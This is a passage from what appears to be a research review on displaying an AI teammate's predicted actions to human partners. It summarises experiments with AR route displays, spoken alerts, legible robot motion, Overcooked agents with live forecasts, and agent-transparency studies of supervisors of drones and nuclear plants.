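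The researchers measured three levels of situation awareness: perceiving what is happening, understanding it and projecting what comes next. They froze the task three times, blanked the view and asked questions about each level. At the first freeze, 13 of the 15 people with AR knew where the robot was relative to them, compared with 7 of the 15 with phones. People with AR did no better on questions about what would happen next, and the estimates suggest they may have done slightly worse. Two of the three questions about the robot's future asked which part of the room it would go to, which may be easier to judge from a map of the whole room than from arrows on the floor.

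AR did not help people notice their surroundings either, such as a toy car crossing their path or a table they would have to duck under. Eye tracking suggests that the AR graphics took up their attention. People with AR looked at their map for 24 percentage points less of the time than the others looked at their phones, but much of the freed attention went to the graphics on the floor and above the robot. They felt that the display distracted them less, although they were no better at answering questions about the room. In a kitchen, a bright line along the upper corridor could draw a cook's eyes away from a pot that is boiling over.

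These results also show why a high awareness score needs a comparison. NYU Tandon's *Seeing Through a Robot's Eyes* reports that people using an AR display of a robot's intentions averaged 86.5 percent on questions of this kind, but we can't tell from that figure alone how much they would have known without the display.

The paths in these experiments came from planning software or from a script. Qu and colleagues, for example, had a researcher steer the robot along a fixed route. The experiments therefore measure how well people use a forecast that is nearly always right. A display for a learned agent will sometimes show a path the agent does not take, and people may find a vivid line on the floor harder to doubt than three small arrows.

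### Announcing an action before or after it happens

Driving studies can vary advance notice directly, because a car can announce a manoeuvre before or after making it. Du, Haspiel and colleagues (2019), in *Look Who's Talking Now*, put 32 people in a simulated fully self-driving car. Each person took four drives of six to eight minutes, each with three unexpected but reasonable manoeuvres. On one drive, the car gave no message. On another, it gave a message seven seconds before each manoeuvre, such as "Oversized vehicle blocking roadway. Slowing down." On a third, it gave a similar message within a second after the manoeuvre. On the remaining drive, it explained what it was about to do and asked for permission seven seconds later.

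People rated the car as more trustworthy when it announced its actions in advance than when it announced them late, stayed silent or asked permission. They also preferred advance announcements to silence and to being asked permission. Averaged across early and late announcements, trust was no higher than with silence, so the timing mattered more than whether the car gave a message at all. Anxiety and mental workload did not differ significantly between the four drives. However, each drive had different events, including a truck stopping abruptly ahead in the late condition, and these may explain some of the difference in trust.

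Asking permission did not have the benefits the researchers expected. People rated the car that asked as less intelligent than the one that only announced its plans. But when they ranked the four drives by trust, they placed these two about equally, above the other two.

Nobody in this experiment had to drive, so it can show how advance notice affects attitudes but not whether it helps people act. A 2015 experiment by Koo and colleagues, which Du and colleagues summarize, did measure driving. All its messages came before the car acted. People felt most positive when the message gave only the reason for the action, but they drove most safely when it gave both the reason and the action. They drove least safely when it gave only the action.

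This last result suggests that it can be a problem for a strategy predictor to give people only a label such as "upper route", which describes the action but not the reason for it. The reason may matter less in the ring kitchen, where both routes are equally sensible, than on a road, where drivers can use it to know what to look out for. But if the agent takes the upper route because a dish is blocking the lower one, a person who hears only "upper route" may walk into the dish.

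### Short alerts and what the listener already knows

Spoken messages leave the eyes free but take time. *Must AI Spell It Out?* (Das, Demberg and Feit, 2026) tested whether an assistant can save time by omitting what the listener can infer. Participants watched a grid of 24 changing numbers, six for each of four drones, and clicked any number that became critical. Each scene lasted about 17 seconds and contained three or four problems. A briefing before each scene told participants about either 75 or 30 percent of the problems to come.

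One assistant described every problem in full and in order of appearance, for example "drone 3, battery low", until it ran out of speaking time. The other used a model of what the listener knew from the briefing. The theory behind it says that a listener who hears message $u$ judges how likely it is to refer to problem $p$ by

$$L(p \mid u) \propto S(u \mid p)\,P(p)$$

where $S(u \mid p)$ is the probability that a speaker would use that message for that problem and $P(p)$ is what the listener expected beforehand. The value of a message is then $\log L(p \mid u) - C(u)$, where $C(u)$ is the cost of saying it.

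Suppose a listener expected drone 3's battery to fail with probability 0.30 and each of the other three batteries with probability 0.01. After hearing "battery low", the listener gives drone 3 a probability of $0.30/0.33$, or 0.91. A second listener, who thought all four batteries equally likely to fail, gives it only 0.25. Naming the drone would raise the first term of the message's value by 0.10 for the first listener and by 1.39 for the second. If the extra words lower the message's value by 0.5, the assistant should use the short message for the first listener and the full one for the second. The real assistant also planned ahead to leave time for later problems.

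Each of the 114 participants worked with one of the two assistants for 20 scenes. Those with the adaptive assistant caught 85.8 percent of the problems, compared with 78.5 percent for the others. Most of the gain came in scenes with little briefing, where the figures were 86.0 and 74.5 percent. When the briefing had covered 75 percent of the problems, the difference was not significant.

People understood the short alerts well. They found a problem that fitted the alert 95.3 percent of the time, compared with 97.9 percent for full alerts. Short alerts lasted an average of 1.7 seconds and full ones 2.8 seconds. People took about 0.6 seconds longer to find the problem after a short alert ended than after a full one, but they still clicked about half a second sooner because the alert was shorter. They did not report that the task was more mentally demanding with short alerts.

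However, the assistants also differed in what they announced. The adaptive assistant gave alerts for 94.1 percent of the problems missing from the briefing, compared with 38.3 percent for the simpler one. The simpler assistant had always used up its speaking time before the latest problems appeared, so it announced none of them, and people caught fewer than half. Much of the gain probably came from using the available time for problems that people did not already know about, so Das and colleagues do not credit it to short wording alone.

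The alerts in this study described problems that had already begun, so the listener could check them against the screen. A forecast describes something that hasn't happened yet, so a vague one may be harder to interpret. In Overcooked at five steps a second, even a short alert of 1.7 seconds lasts more than eight steps, twice as long as a trip round the ring. A spoken route would therefore have to come during the four seconds while the soup cooks. A person who has repeatedly seen the agent take the upper route may need to hear only "switching".

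### Showing doubt and several candidate strategies

The designer of a display that shows several candidates first has to decide which of them count as the same. In the earlier example of an agent that might pause before setting off, the most likely exact sequence follows the upper route, at 40 percent. But the sequences that follow the lower route, with and without the pause, add up to 60 percent, and a person choosing a corridor needs that total. Grouping the sequences by strategy before selecting the most likely one therefore changes the prediction from the upper route to the lower route.

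The display could then draw both routes, with a thicker line for the likelier one. The person would have a fallback if the agent took the less likely route, but would also have a second path to look at. Das and colleagues offer some related evidence. When a short alert fitted two real problems, people caught both 70 percent of the time, and they caught a smaller share of the problems as the number an alert could refer to rose. Two candidate routes differ from two real problems because only one route will turn out to be right, but a busy cook is still unlikely to make good use of a list of five.

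Du and colleagues cite two driving studies from 2013 in which showing drivers the car's uncertainty improved their situation awareness and their knowledge of its limits. That is a reason to show uncertainty instead of leaving the display blank when confidence falls below a threshold. If the two routes are equally likely, the display can still show that the agent is about to set off. The person might then finish plating a soup before entering either corridor.

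When the agent matches none of the known strategies, the display should look clearly different, for example by replacing the line with a question mark over the agent. A faint line along the upper route would still suggest that the agent is probably going that way.

### Acting so that no display is needed

An agent can also make itself predictable through its movements. In 2013, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa studied legible motion, which quickly reveals the robot's goal. The first actions of a legible plan make $P(G \mid S, a_1, \dots, a_t)$ high, where $G$ is the goal, $S$ the starting state and $a_1$ to $a_t$ the actions seen so far. A robot arm reaching for the left of two cups might swing further left than it needs to, so that people watching don't think it is reaching for the one on the right.

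Legible motion does not help when the goal is already known and the question is how the robot will reach it. Fisac, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves*, introduced t-predictability for this case. It is the probability that an observer who knows the goal and has seen the first $t$ actions correctly guesses all the rest:

$$\mathcal{P}_t = P(a_{t+1}, \dots, a_T \mid S, G, a_1, \dots, a_t)$$

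To calculate it, they assumed that people expect a robot to be roughly efficient. If $c$ is the cost of the remaining actions, such as the distance still to travel, then

$$\mathcal{P}_t = \frac{e^{-\beta c(a_{t+1:T})}}{\sum_{\tilde{a}} e^{-\beta c(\tilde{a}_{t+1:T})}}$$

where the sum covers every possible way of finishing the task from that point and $\beta$ sets how strongly the observer expects efficiency. The planner chooses the complete plan with the highest value. Since long ways of finishing add little to the sum, it can save time by including only the shortest ones. For $t = 1$, this shortcut chose the same plan as the full calculation in 242 of 270 test layouts.

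For example, suppose a robot has to visit several targets and that, after the first one, only two orders are plausible for the rest. The shortest plan travels 2 metres to the first target, and the two remaining routes are 8.0 and 8.1 metres long. With $\beta = 1$, an observer guesses the right order with probability 0.52. Another plan travels 3 metres to a different first target, and the remaining routes are 8 and 11 metres long. This raises the probability to 0.95 but lengthens the whole journey from 10 metres to 11. The formula includes no penalty for the first $t$ actions, so the planner can choose a very wasteful beginning.

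Fisac and colleagues tested the method online with 200 people, who watched a simulated robot visit none, one or two of its five or six targets and then guessed the order of the rest. The robot followed either the shortest plan or one of two plans designed to be clearer, one after the first target and the other after the second. People who had seen one target guessed best with the plan designed for one. Those who had seen two did better with either of the clearer plans, which did not differ significantly from each other, than with the shortest. Those who had seen none guessed best with the shortest plan. The formula predicted people's accuracy well, with a correlation of 0.87. The researchers had picked layouts where they expected large gains from the method, so the benefit in an ordinary task may be smaller.

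In a second experiment, 14 people worked with a real robot that visited five targets projected onto the floor. Each person used a phone to steer a small robot ball to the third, fourth and fifth targets, where it had to switch off a sensor before the larger robot arrived. People succeeded significantly more often when the larger robot followed a plan designed to be clear after one target than when it took the shortest path. They also predicted the order of its targets more accurately with the clearer plan, and 12 of the 14 preferred working with the robot when it followed that plan.

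The odd first moves also drew complaints in the online experiment. Some people found the plan designed for two targets misleading, and those who had seen fewer than two targets called it useless or unintuitive. Fisac and colleagues suggest that planning for a weighted mixture of values of $t$ would work better than optimizing for one.

In the ring kitchen, the agent's first move makes the rest of its trip obvious, but by then the person has moved too. It would help more if the agent always travelled clockwise, taking the upper route to the top right and the lower route back. A person who also travelled clockwise would never meet it head-on, and since both routes take four moves, neither cook would lose any time. But this requires control over the agent's policy, which not every team has.

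### When to speak

A row of arrows that changes at every step gives a person 400 updates in one game of Overcooked. If the agent crosses the kitchen 40 times, a display that names its route before each crossing gives 40 updates. If the agent changes route on a quarter of those trips, a display that shows a message only when the route changes gives 10. Three rules could help decide which messages are worth interrupting the person for.

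The first is to show the forecast just before a strategy-critical state, such as the junction between the two routes, but only if the agent's choice there affects the person.

The system can also announce a change of strategy immediately, because the person may still be acting on the old forecast. But if it announces only changes, the person can't tell whether silence means that the strategy is the same or that the predictor has crashed. A small label that always shows the current strategy, and disappears if the predictor stops working, would avoid this.

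The last rule is to notify the human partner before the AI does something that is hard to reverse, even when the forecast is less certain. For example, notice matters more before an onion goes into the pot, where it has to stay, than before a dish goes on the wrong counter, where a cook can pick it up again.

None of these experiments tested the three rules directly. The best evidence for announcing changes comes from Das and colleagues, whose adaptive assistant focused on what the briefing had left out, but they also changed the wording and timing of the alerts. Du and colleagues showed that people trust advance notice more than late notice, but their car announced every unexpected manoeuvre, and most of its actions, such as slowing down or changing route, were easy to undo. The rule about strategy-critical states follows from the reasoning about branching points and has no comparable evidence.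 Researchers could test it by giving two groups the same predictor, showing one group a forecast at every step and the other only before junctions, and comparing how many soups each group makes.

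## Experiments with learned teammates

Wang and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether live predictions help people work with a trained agent. They recruited 87 people aged 18 to 55, mostly online, and split them into three groups. One group saw the trained predictor's forecast of the agent's next three actions as a trail of arrows, another saw random arrows, and the third saw none. After a tutorial, everyone played ten 80-second games of Overcooked, one with the self-play agent and one with the FCP agent in each of five layouts. Teams earned the usual 20 points per soup, plus partial credit for soups they had started but not finished when time ran out.

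### Higher scores in four kitchens out of five

In Coordination Ring, Double Rings, Double Counters and Matrix, teams with the trained predictor scored significantly higher than teams with no arrows. The forecasts helped with both agents, even the FCP agent, which was trained to cooperate with strangers and was already the much better partner.

The paper plots the average scores but does not list them, so the size of the gain has to come from the statistical tests. Each test covered one layout and one agent, and compared about 29 people who saw trained forecasts with about 29 who saw no arrows. The difference between two groups, measured in standard deviations, is

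$$d = t\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_1} + \frac{1}{n_2}}$$

where $t$ is the test statistic and $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the group sizes. With groups this small, a difference counts as significant only if $t$ is at least about 2.0, which makes $d$ at least 0.53. The average person with forecasts therefore scored higher than about 70 percent of the people without them. The true gain may be smaller, because small groups tend to reach significance when chance has exaggerated the difference.

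Wang and colleagues also analyzed the results from all five layouts together. A person's group accounted for only about 2.5 percent of the variation in ranked scores with the self-play agent and 3.6 percent with the FCP agent. These figures are low partly because they include the fifth layout, and probably also because some kitchens yield more soups than others regardless of the display.

In the fifth layout, Clear Division, the three groups scored about the same. Replays showed that most teams had settled on the obvious plan, with one cook filling the pots at the top while the other served. The more cooperative FCP agent had no notable advantage there either. Poor forecasts cannot explain the similar scores, because in games with people the predictor was more accurate in this layout than in Matrix, where the forecasts still helped. Forecasts seem to help when the person has a choice to make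 that depends on the agent.

However, everyone played the layouts in the same order, with Clear Division last. By then they had played eight games, so they may have already learned through practice some of what the forecasts offered. Shuffling the order would separate the effect of practice from that of the layout.

### What the random arrows rule out

People who saw random arrows scored no higher than people who saw none. Nobody told them the arrows were random, so they had as much reason to expect help as people who saw trained forecasts. The gain from trained forecasts therefore cannot come from a placebo effect or from moving arrows drawing attention to the agent.

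The comparison with random arrows does not show that the gain came from looking ahead, because an arrow pointing the way the agent is already moving would also give true information without needing a predictor. Adding a fourth group with such arrows would show how much the forecast itself adds. Random arrows also differ from a real predictor's errors, which are harder to spot because they look plausible.

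After each game, people rated from 1 to 7 how well they could predict the agent's intention. People shown trained forecasts gave higher ratings than both other groups, while random arrows made no significant difference. These ratings reflect how aware people felt. To measure what they knew, the researchers would have had to pause the game and ask where the agent was going, as Qu and colleagues did in their experiment with AR glasses.

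People who saw trained forecasts also rated the cooperation as more efficient than people who saw random arrows did, by about 0.3 standard deviations with the self-play agent and 0.5 with the FCP agent. They scored higher than people who saw no arrows, but did not clearly rate the cooperation as more efficient. Each person saw only one kind of display, so they could not compare it with the others. The tests on these ratings also treat four games by the same person as if four different people had played them, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

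### Naming the agent's next task

Fernandes and Sardinha (2026), in *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, tested something close to the goal display that Wang and colleagues had proposed. The study's Overcooked agent has a manager network that picks one of twelve subtasks at every step, such as putting an onion in a pot, and worker networks that choose the moves to carry it out. A program can read the subtask directly from the manager network, without a separate predictor.

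In pilot games, showing every subtask overwhelmed people, so the researchers limited messages to four occasions: when the person blocked the agent's path, when the agent chose an essential subtask, when it switched subtasks, and when it had travelled a set distance since the last message. At least six seconds had to pass between messages. A typical message was "I want to put onion in pot".

The 38 participants each played four 80-second games in Counter Circuit, another ring-shaped kitchen. Fourteen saw the messages as text, ten heard them and fourteen received none. Participants who received messages averaged 114 points, while those who received none averaged 125. The difference was not significant, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the effect of messages runs from a loss of about 25 points to a gain of about 4. The smallest gain that Wang and colleagues could have detected in a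 single layout, half a standard deviation, would be about 10 points. The study was too small to show that messages do harm, but it makes a benefit of that size unlikely in this setting.

The content of the messages may explain the difference between the two studies. A cook who knows that the agent is taking an onion to the pot does not know which way it will go around the ring, but an arrow shows this. The manager also chose a subtask afresh at every step, so the agent sometimes abandoned one it had just announced. Several people in the text group said they had not noticed the messages until later games. Most participants were also experienced gamers, who may need less help.

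People who heard the messages improved by 11.2 points per game, those who read them by 8.0 and those who received none by 5.4. Fernandes and Sardinha suggest that messages may help people learn about the agent faster, although these differences were not significant either. The groups that improved faster did not end up with higher scores, so they probably started with lower ones, and the messages may have hindered people during the first games.

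### More trust without more soup

In *Trusting Artificial Agents*, Le Guillou, Prévot and Berberian (2023) found that showing people an agent's plan improved how they felt but not how well they performed. Sixty people each played 50 short games of Overcooked, and half of them saw the agent's overall goal, immediate goal and next movements. The agent used a planning algorithm adapted from Carroll and colleagues, so the display could show its own plan without a trained predictor.

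People who saw the intentions trusted the agent more and thought it contributed more to the team. If one person is picked at random from each group, the one who saw the intentions reports more trust about 64 percent of the time. People who saw the intentions also pressed fewer keys, and their scores did not differ significantly from the other group's.

Across all participants, those who thought the agent contributed more tended to have lower scores. Le Guillou and colleagues conclude that acting alone worked better in this set-up than trying to coordinate. A person who can see what the agent is about to do may leave more of the work to it, which raises the score only if the agent does that work well.

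A larger online experiment had a similar result when the display showed the agent's belief about the person's own goal. *Gap the (Theory of) Mind* (2025) used a task in which a person walks to one of several stations while an agent infers which one and fetches the right tool. It compared three conditions for sharing the agent's belief, using data from 279 people. Sharing the belief improved how people perceived the collaboration but not how well the team performed. A person who sees that the agent has guessed wrong could in principle take a path that makes the goal clearer, but an agent that revises its guess after every step may correct itself almost as quickly.

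### Messages from a language-model teammate

In *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied an agent that could write its own messages. Their version of Overcooked has a ring-shaped kitchen and three kinds of burger with overlapping ingredients, so a partner who picks up bread could be making any of them. Announcing which burger they are making should therefore help the cooks, who may otherwise both make the same one.

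Fixed rules controlled the agent from moment to moment. Every 25 steps, the language model GPT-4o mini adjusted the agent's priorities and could send the person a message of fewer than ten words. The person could click buttons to send ready-made messages, such as a request for bread.

The researchers analysed data from 68 people in four groups, which differed in who could send messages. Everyone played three games with a version of the agent that kept a written summary of the person's habits and three with a version that did not. The table shows the average of each person's best score:

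| Who could send messages | Agent without a summary of the person | Agent with a summary |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 177.2 | 180.8 |
| Only the person | 175.6 | 168.5 |
| Only the agent | 168.5 | 169.7 |
| Both | 163.8 | 165.0 |

Zhang and colleagues report that communication significantly affected scores and that silent teams did best. Teams in which only the agent sent messages scored about 10 points less than silent teams, a smaller difference than the 15 points earned by the simplest burger. Most people who could send messages sent fewer than one per game, so typing or clicking cannot have taken much of their time. Most people who received messages said they found it hard to pay attention to them and watched the agent instead.

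Some people did use the messages and reported skipping tasks that the agent had said it was already handling, which is the intended benefit of a forecast. For the group as a whole, the effort of reading the messages seems to have outweighed that benefit. The messages also appeared in a chat box away from the action, while the arrows in the study by Wang and colleagues appeared where the agent was about to walk.

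Using each person's best game could hide a benefit that appears only before people know the agent. Comparing first games would be more informative, since that is when people have the most to learn from an announcement.

Giving the agent a summary of the person's habits did not significantly change scores in games with people, although it had raised the agent's average from 115.5 to 136 in games with a scripted partner. People still felt that the agent with the summary understood them better, by about a third of a standard deviation. They did not know which agent was which, and judged how well an agent understood them mainly by whether it did jobs that complemented their own.

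### Explanations while building a house

Skill may determine whether a person benefits from information shown during a task. In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022) asked people to build a four-level house in Minecraft with an agent's help. The agent gathered and crafted materials, but only the person could build.

The agent followed small decision trees, which reach a conclusion by checking a short series of conditions. One tree inferred what the person was doing, and another used that inference to choose the agent's action. The researchers compared three displays. One gave no explanation, another gave a short status line with the trees' current conclusions, and the third showed the full trees with the active branches highlighted. With the full trees, a person could work out what the agent would do if the situation changed.

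In the first experiment, 48 people watched games that stopped every two minutes for questions. Both the status line and the full trees improved participants' understanding of the agent's decisions, but only the full trees significantly improved their predictions of what it would do next.

In the second experiment, 30 people with at least 20 hours of Minecraft experience built the house with each display. The researchers divided them into 17 experts and 13 novices based on how long they took to build alone. Novices finished significantly faster with the status line than with no explanation, and also faster than with the full trees. After allowing for differences between people, the display explained about 30 percent of the remaining variation in novices' times. Experts took longer with an explanation than without one. They were also slower when the display included the agent's inference about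 their actions than when it showed only how the agent chose its own.

The full trees were best at helping people anticipate the agent's actions when they only had to watch, but did not help them build faster. Reading a tree takes attention that a builder needs for the house. Experts may also have had little to learn from the trees, because the researchers had tuned the agent to be cooperative and it may have behaved much as experts would expect. Even so, participants overall rated the agent with the full trees as more intelligent and a better teammate than the agent with no explanation.

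The researchers divided the participants into experts and novices only after looking at the data, and 13 novices are too few to settle how much a status line helps. Everyone could see the agent's view of the game throughout, so even the group without explanations knew where it was and what it was carrying. The agent's trees were written by hand, so the explanations were always correct. A predictor of a trained agent would sometimes be wrong, and novices may be less able to notice.

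### Learning the strategy before play

People who learn the agent's strategy beforehand can avoid reading during the task. Pandya and colleagues tested this with the maze and crossing tasks from which they had extracted landmark states. They recruited 49 people and analysed data from 43 after removing sessions with technical errors. Before the first game, people in three groups each saw one strategy, either as captioned pictures of its landmarks, as a video that paused at the landmarks, or as a plain video. A fourth group received no explanation.

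In the maze, people who saw landmarks finished their first game significantly faster than people who got no explanation, while plain videos did not help significantly. In the crossing task, all three kinds of explanation helped. The type of explanation accounted for 25 percent of the variation in first-game times in the maze and 67 percent in the crossing task. These are large effects, but the groups without explanations had only seven or eight people.

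The crossing task gives clearer evidence because its robots kept to their strategy whatever the person did. In the maze, the robot watched the person's first moves and switched to the strategy the person seemed to be following. The researchers added this switching after a pilot in which the original trained policy completed one of the strategies with only 25 percent of participants. The explanation in the maze was therefore partly a proposal that the person could accept or ignore.

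The robot then explained and played the remaining strategies one by one. People who received no explanations tended to repeat whatever had worked the first time, so they saw fewer of the possible strategies. In the last game, everyone played with a new partner that picked a strategy at random and did not announce it. The four groups took about the same amount of time.

Pandya and colleagues think that by then participants had learned as much from practice as they would from an explanation, at least in the maze, where every game started from the same position. A simpler reason to expect little benefit is that knowing the possible strategies does not reveal which one a silent partner has chosen. A live strategy prediction would provide that information, but the experiment did not include one. The results support telling people the agent's strategy just before they need it, but do not show whether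 a system can do so during the task.

*Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (Paleja, Munje and colleagues, 2024) reports a follow-up to the Minecraft study, using Overcooked and agents trained by reinforcement learning. Fifty people in five groups played four games in each of two kitchens. Two of the groups worked with the same agent, which used a decision tree. The group that saw the tree between games had no measurable advantage over the group that didn't.

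With ten people per group, a test like this can detect only a difference of nearly one standard deviation. The trees were also very small, with two possible outcomes in one kitchen and three in the other, so people may have worked out the agent's behaviour after a game or two. People in another group could edit the tree between games, and they scored significantly higher than those who could only look at it in the kitchen where the cooks could choose whether to work together. An FCP agent based on an ordinary neural network, whose workings were hidden, also beat the visible but unchangeable tree in both kitchens, so knowing what the tree agent would do did not make up for its weaker play.

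The paper also illustrates this limit with a game in the ring kitchen. A person tries to pass ingredients across the central counter, which saves both cooks the walk. The agent, one of those published by Carroll and colleagues, has not learned to work this way. It stands still for about 80 percent of the rest of the game, and the team scores nothing. When the person instead copies the agent and carries everything round clockwise, the team scores 40. A prediction could have led the person to the clockwise routine sooner, but the agent would still have been unable to follow the better plan of passing ingredients across the counter.

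General knowledge about an agent can also change how people work without changing the result. In *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025), 60 people flew a simulated surveillance aircraft alongside a second one flown by an agent that followed fixed rules. The team had to identify targets, then fly closer to identify their weapons, which could damage the aircraft. One group of 20 first read a six-page document about the agent, another practised with it for one round, and a control group did neither. All three groups then played four rounds of four minutes.

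People in the first two groups were quicker to send the agent to identify weapons, a sensible choice because its aircraft could take more damage. The control group moved towards the same strategy in later rounds. Average scores were 1,287 with the document, 1,295 with practice and 1,275 with neither. These differences are small, but the scores varied so much that the study could have missed a real difference of up to about 10 percent.

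Bowers and colleagues found that the document made people cautious. Many readers left all the dangerous work to the agent, which protected their own aircraft but meant they could not finish early and collect the bonus for doing so. Eight readers said they needed one or two rounds before they could apply what they had read. In interviews, 23 of the 60 participants said that knowing how the agent chose its path and targets was useful because it let them anticipate what it would do. Most found the exact formulas behind its priorities too complex to use in play.

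### Predicting an opponent

The clearest gain in a team's results comes from an experiment on predicting an opponent's moves. In *Providing predictions of adversary movements in a gridworld environment*, Coady, Dysart and colleagues (2023) trained a network to forecast a pursuer's next move on a grid. A person or computer agent had to reach a target before the pursuer caught them.

| Who tried to reach the target | Success without predictions | Success with predictions |
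|---|---|---|
| Computer agent alone | 73.5% | 89.4% |
| Person alone | 96.7% | 96.9% |
| Person and computer agent | 84.1% | 95.0% |

People playing alone could see the whole grid and had no time pressure, so they could work out the pursuer's next move themselves and had almost no room to improve. The team's gain must therefore have come mainly from the computer agent, as Coady and colleagues also conclude. The predictions gave that agent its only information about the pursuer, including where it was as well as where it would probably go, so the experiment does not isolate the value of the forecast.

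Even with predictions, the team succeeded slightly less often than people did alone, although it had to keep two players safe instead of one. Only four people took part. The experiment suggests that predictions in human-machine teams generally should go to whichever partner lacks the information and can act on it.

### The studies side by side

Only Wang and colleagues combined a trained agent with a separate predictor and a live display. The other studies test only parts of the idea.

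| Study | What people learned | When | Sample | Outcome | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | The agent's next three actions | Live | 87 | Higher scores in four of five kitchens | No comparison with a simple display of the agent's current direction |
| Fernandes and Sardinha | The agent's current subtask | Live, at selected moments | 38 | No significant change in scores | Small groups of mostly experienced gamers |
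| Le Guillou and colleagues | The agent's goals and next movements | Live | 60 | More trust, similar scores | Simple planning agent that was a poor partner |
| *Gap the (Theory of) Mind* | The agent's belief about the person's goal | Live | 279 | Better impressions, no better performance | No prediction of the agent's own actions |
| Zhang and colleagues | The agent's intentions, in its own words | Live, up to once every 25 steps | 68 | Best scores without any messages | Counts only each person's best game |
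| Paleja and colleagues, Minecraft | The agent's current decision or its full rules | Live | 30 | Status line helped novices, explanations slowed experts | Hand-written agent, groups formed after the fact |
| Pandya and colleagues | The strategy for the coming game | Before play | 43 | Faster first games, no benefit with a silent new partner | Seven or eight people without explanations |
| Paleja and colleagues, Overcooked | The agent's decision tree | Between games | 50 | No benefit from seeing the tree alone | Ten people per group, very small trees |
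| Bowers and colleagues | How the agent works in general | Before play | 60 | Different strategies, similar scores | Rule-based agent, widely varying scores |
| Coady and colleagues | An opponent's next move | Live, without time pressure | 4 | Teams improved, people alone did not | Computer partner had no information about the opponent without predictions |

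## Evidence from people supervising automated systems

Human-factors researchers have studied how much a display should show people who supervise drones, robots or a nuclear plant. These supervisors mostly approve plans or watch for faults, so they usually have more time than a cook in the ring kitchen. Like the cook, they depend on a machine whose next step they may not be able to guess.

### What the system is doing, why, and what it expects

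Many of the studies use a model from the US Army Research Laboratory. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, sorted the information a system can display into three levels:

| Level | What the display shows | Example from the ring kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| 1: what the system is doing | Current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions | "Taking the upper route to the pot" |
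| 2: why | Reasoning, and the constraints behind it | "A dish is blocking the lower route" |
| 3: what it expects to happen | Predicted consequences, chance of success and uncertainty | "Soup ready in 24 steps, 90 percent likely" |

The levels correspond to perceiving a situation, understanding it and predicting how it will develop, but a display need not include all three. Someone short of time may need only the proposed action and its expected outcome.

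Advance knowledge of what an agent will do belongs mainly to level 1, even though it concerns the future. Chen and colleagues give the example of a map that shows a vehicle's possible route as a dashed line, which becomes solid when the operator confirms the plan. Level 3 covers the results of following that route. Researchers typically compare a display that already shows the plan with one that adds reasons or expected outcomes. Because both groups can see the plan, these experiments don't measure how much knowing it helps.

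Chen and colleagues expected that giving operators more information would increase their workload, although a program could offset some of the increase by calculating the chance of success for them. They also cite a 2013 study of air traffic control by Bass and colleagues, in which colours and symbols that showed uncertainty about the environment were helpful, but adding the aircraft's projected paths did not significantly improve accuracy.

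### Results from 17 experiments

For a systematic review, van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, screened 1,575 papers and found 17 experimental studies that compared more and less transparent systems in safety-critical work. Nine measured situation awareness, and each found an improvement, no effect or a mixture of the two. The other results depended on what people had to do:

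| Task | Studies | Workload | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the system's proposals | 6 | No change | More correct decisions in three of the four studies that measured them, mixed effects on speed |
| Supervising and stepping in | 5 | Mostly lower, but higher in one study | Mostly better, but worse in one nuclear experiment |
| Only watching | 6 | Mixed | No difference in the one study that measured it |

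Only two studies found an increase in workload. In one, people looked at the display for longer at a time. In the other, people supervised a robot, and the researchers attributed the increase to the extra text.

In nuclear simulator experiments, showing operators what automation was doing both helped and harmed their performance. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (2019) reports experiments with licensed operators in a full-scope simulator of a power plant. In the first two, the display showed what automatic equipment was doing, partly next to the components it controlled. Operators responded faster to faults, detected more of them and found the task less complex. In the third, an agent ran the start-up of the whole plant, and separate screens showed its activities. Operators then noticed fewer deviations in the plant and checked less of the system's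 information.

Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the separate screens drew attention away from the plant, and that operators could not follow both at once. The experiment also used a different kind of automation, so the position of the information may not fully explain the result. Still, their suggestion fits the finding by Qu and colleagues that people using AR glasses looked at the graphics instead of the room.

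The review did not combine the results into an average effect. Twelve of the 17 studies used students or other people without expertise in the job, and sample sizes ranged from 10 to 176. Results also depended on how researchers measured awareness. In a study that used two methods, transparency improved people's scores on questions about the situation but not their ratings of their own awareness.

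Researchers disagree about whether transparency improves performance overall. Chen, Barnes and colleagues report that performance consistently improved in their experiments as agents became more transparent. But Rajabiyazdi, in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, combined ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves performance on average. In an experiment with 24 chemical engineering students, Rajabiyazdi (2023) also found no evidence that showing a decision aid's reasons improved reliance, trust, task efficacy or workload. Averaging over different tasks may hide a benefit in some of them, so it helps to look at a series of experiments that used the same task.

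### Choosing between two unmanned vehicles

Researchers at the University of Western Australia have run several experiments in which people choose one of two unmanned vehicles for a mission. A map shows each vehicle's route, travel time, fuel consumption and risk of discovery. Conditions on the route, such as traffic or rain, can change the time, fuel or risk, and the importance of each varies by mission. A program recommends a vehicle but sometimes fails to account for a condition or miscalculates its effect. For example, if one vehicle needs 12 minutes and the other 14, but traffic adds four minutes to the first, a program that leaves out the traffic will incorrectly rate the first as faster.

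Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, gave 131 students 200 of these missions, with 25 seconds for each. The program was right 75 percent of the time, slightly above the 70 percent that researchers often treat as the minimum for a useful aid. On half the missions, the display showed only how the program weighted the three criteria. On the other half, it also showed which vehicle the program judged better on each criterion and how it had calculated the scores. The table gives the results for the 64 students who saw no further information:

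| Measure | Simple display | Detailed display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations accepted | 85% | 91% |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.9 seconds | 10.7 seconds |
| Workload (1 to 10) | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 2.3 | 2.6 |

Because three quarters of the recommendations were correct, the display raised the students' overall accuracy from about 82 to 86 percent. Accepting every recommendation would have given 75 percent. The display also saved time because the students could check the program's arithmetic instead of doing it all themselves.

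### Adding the program's confidence

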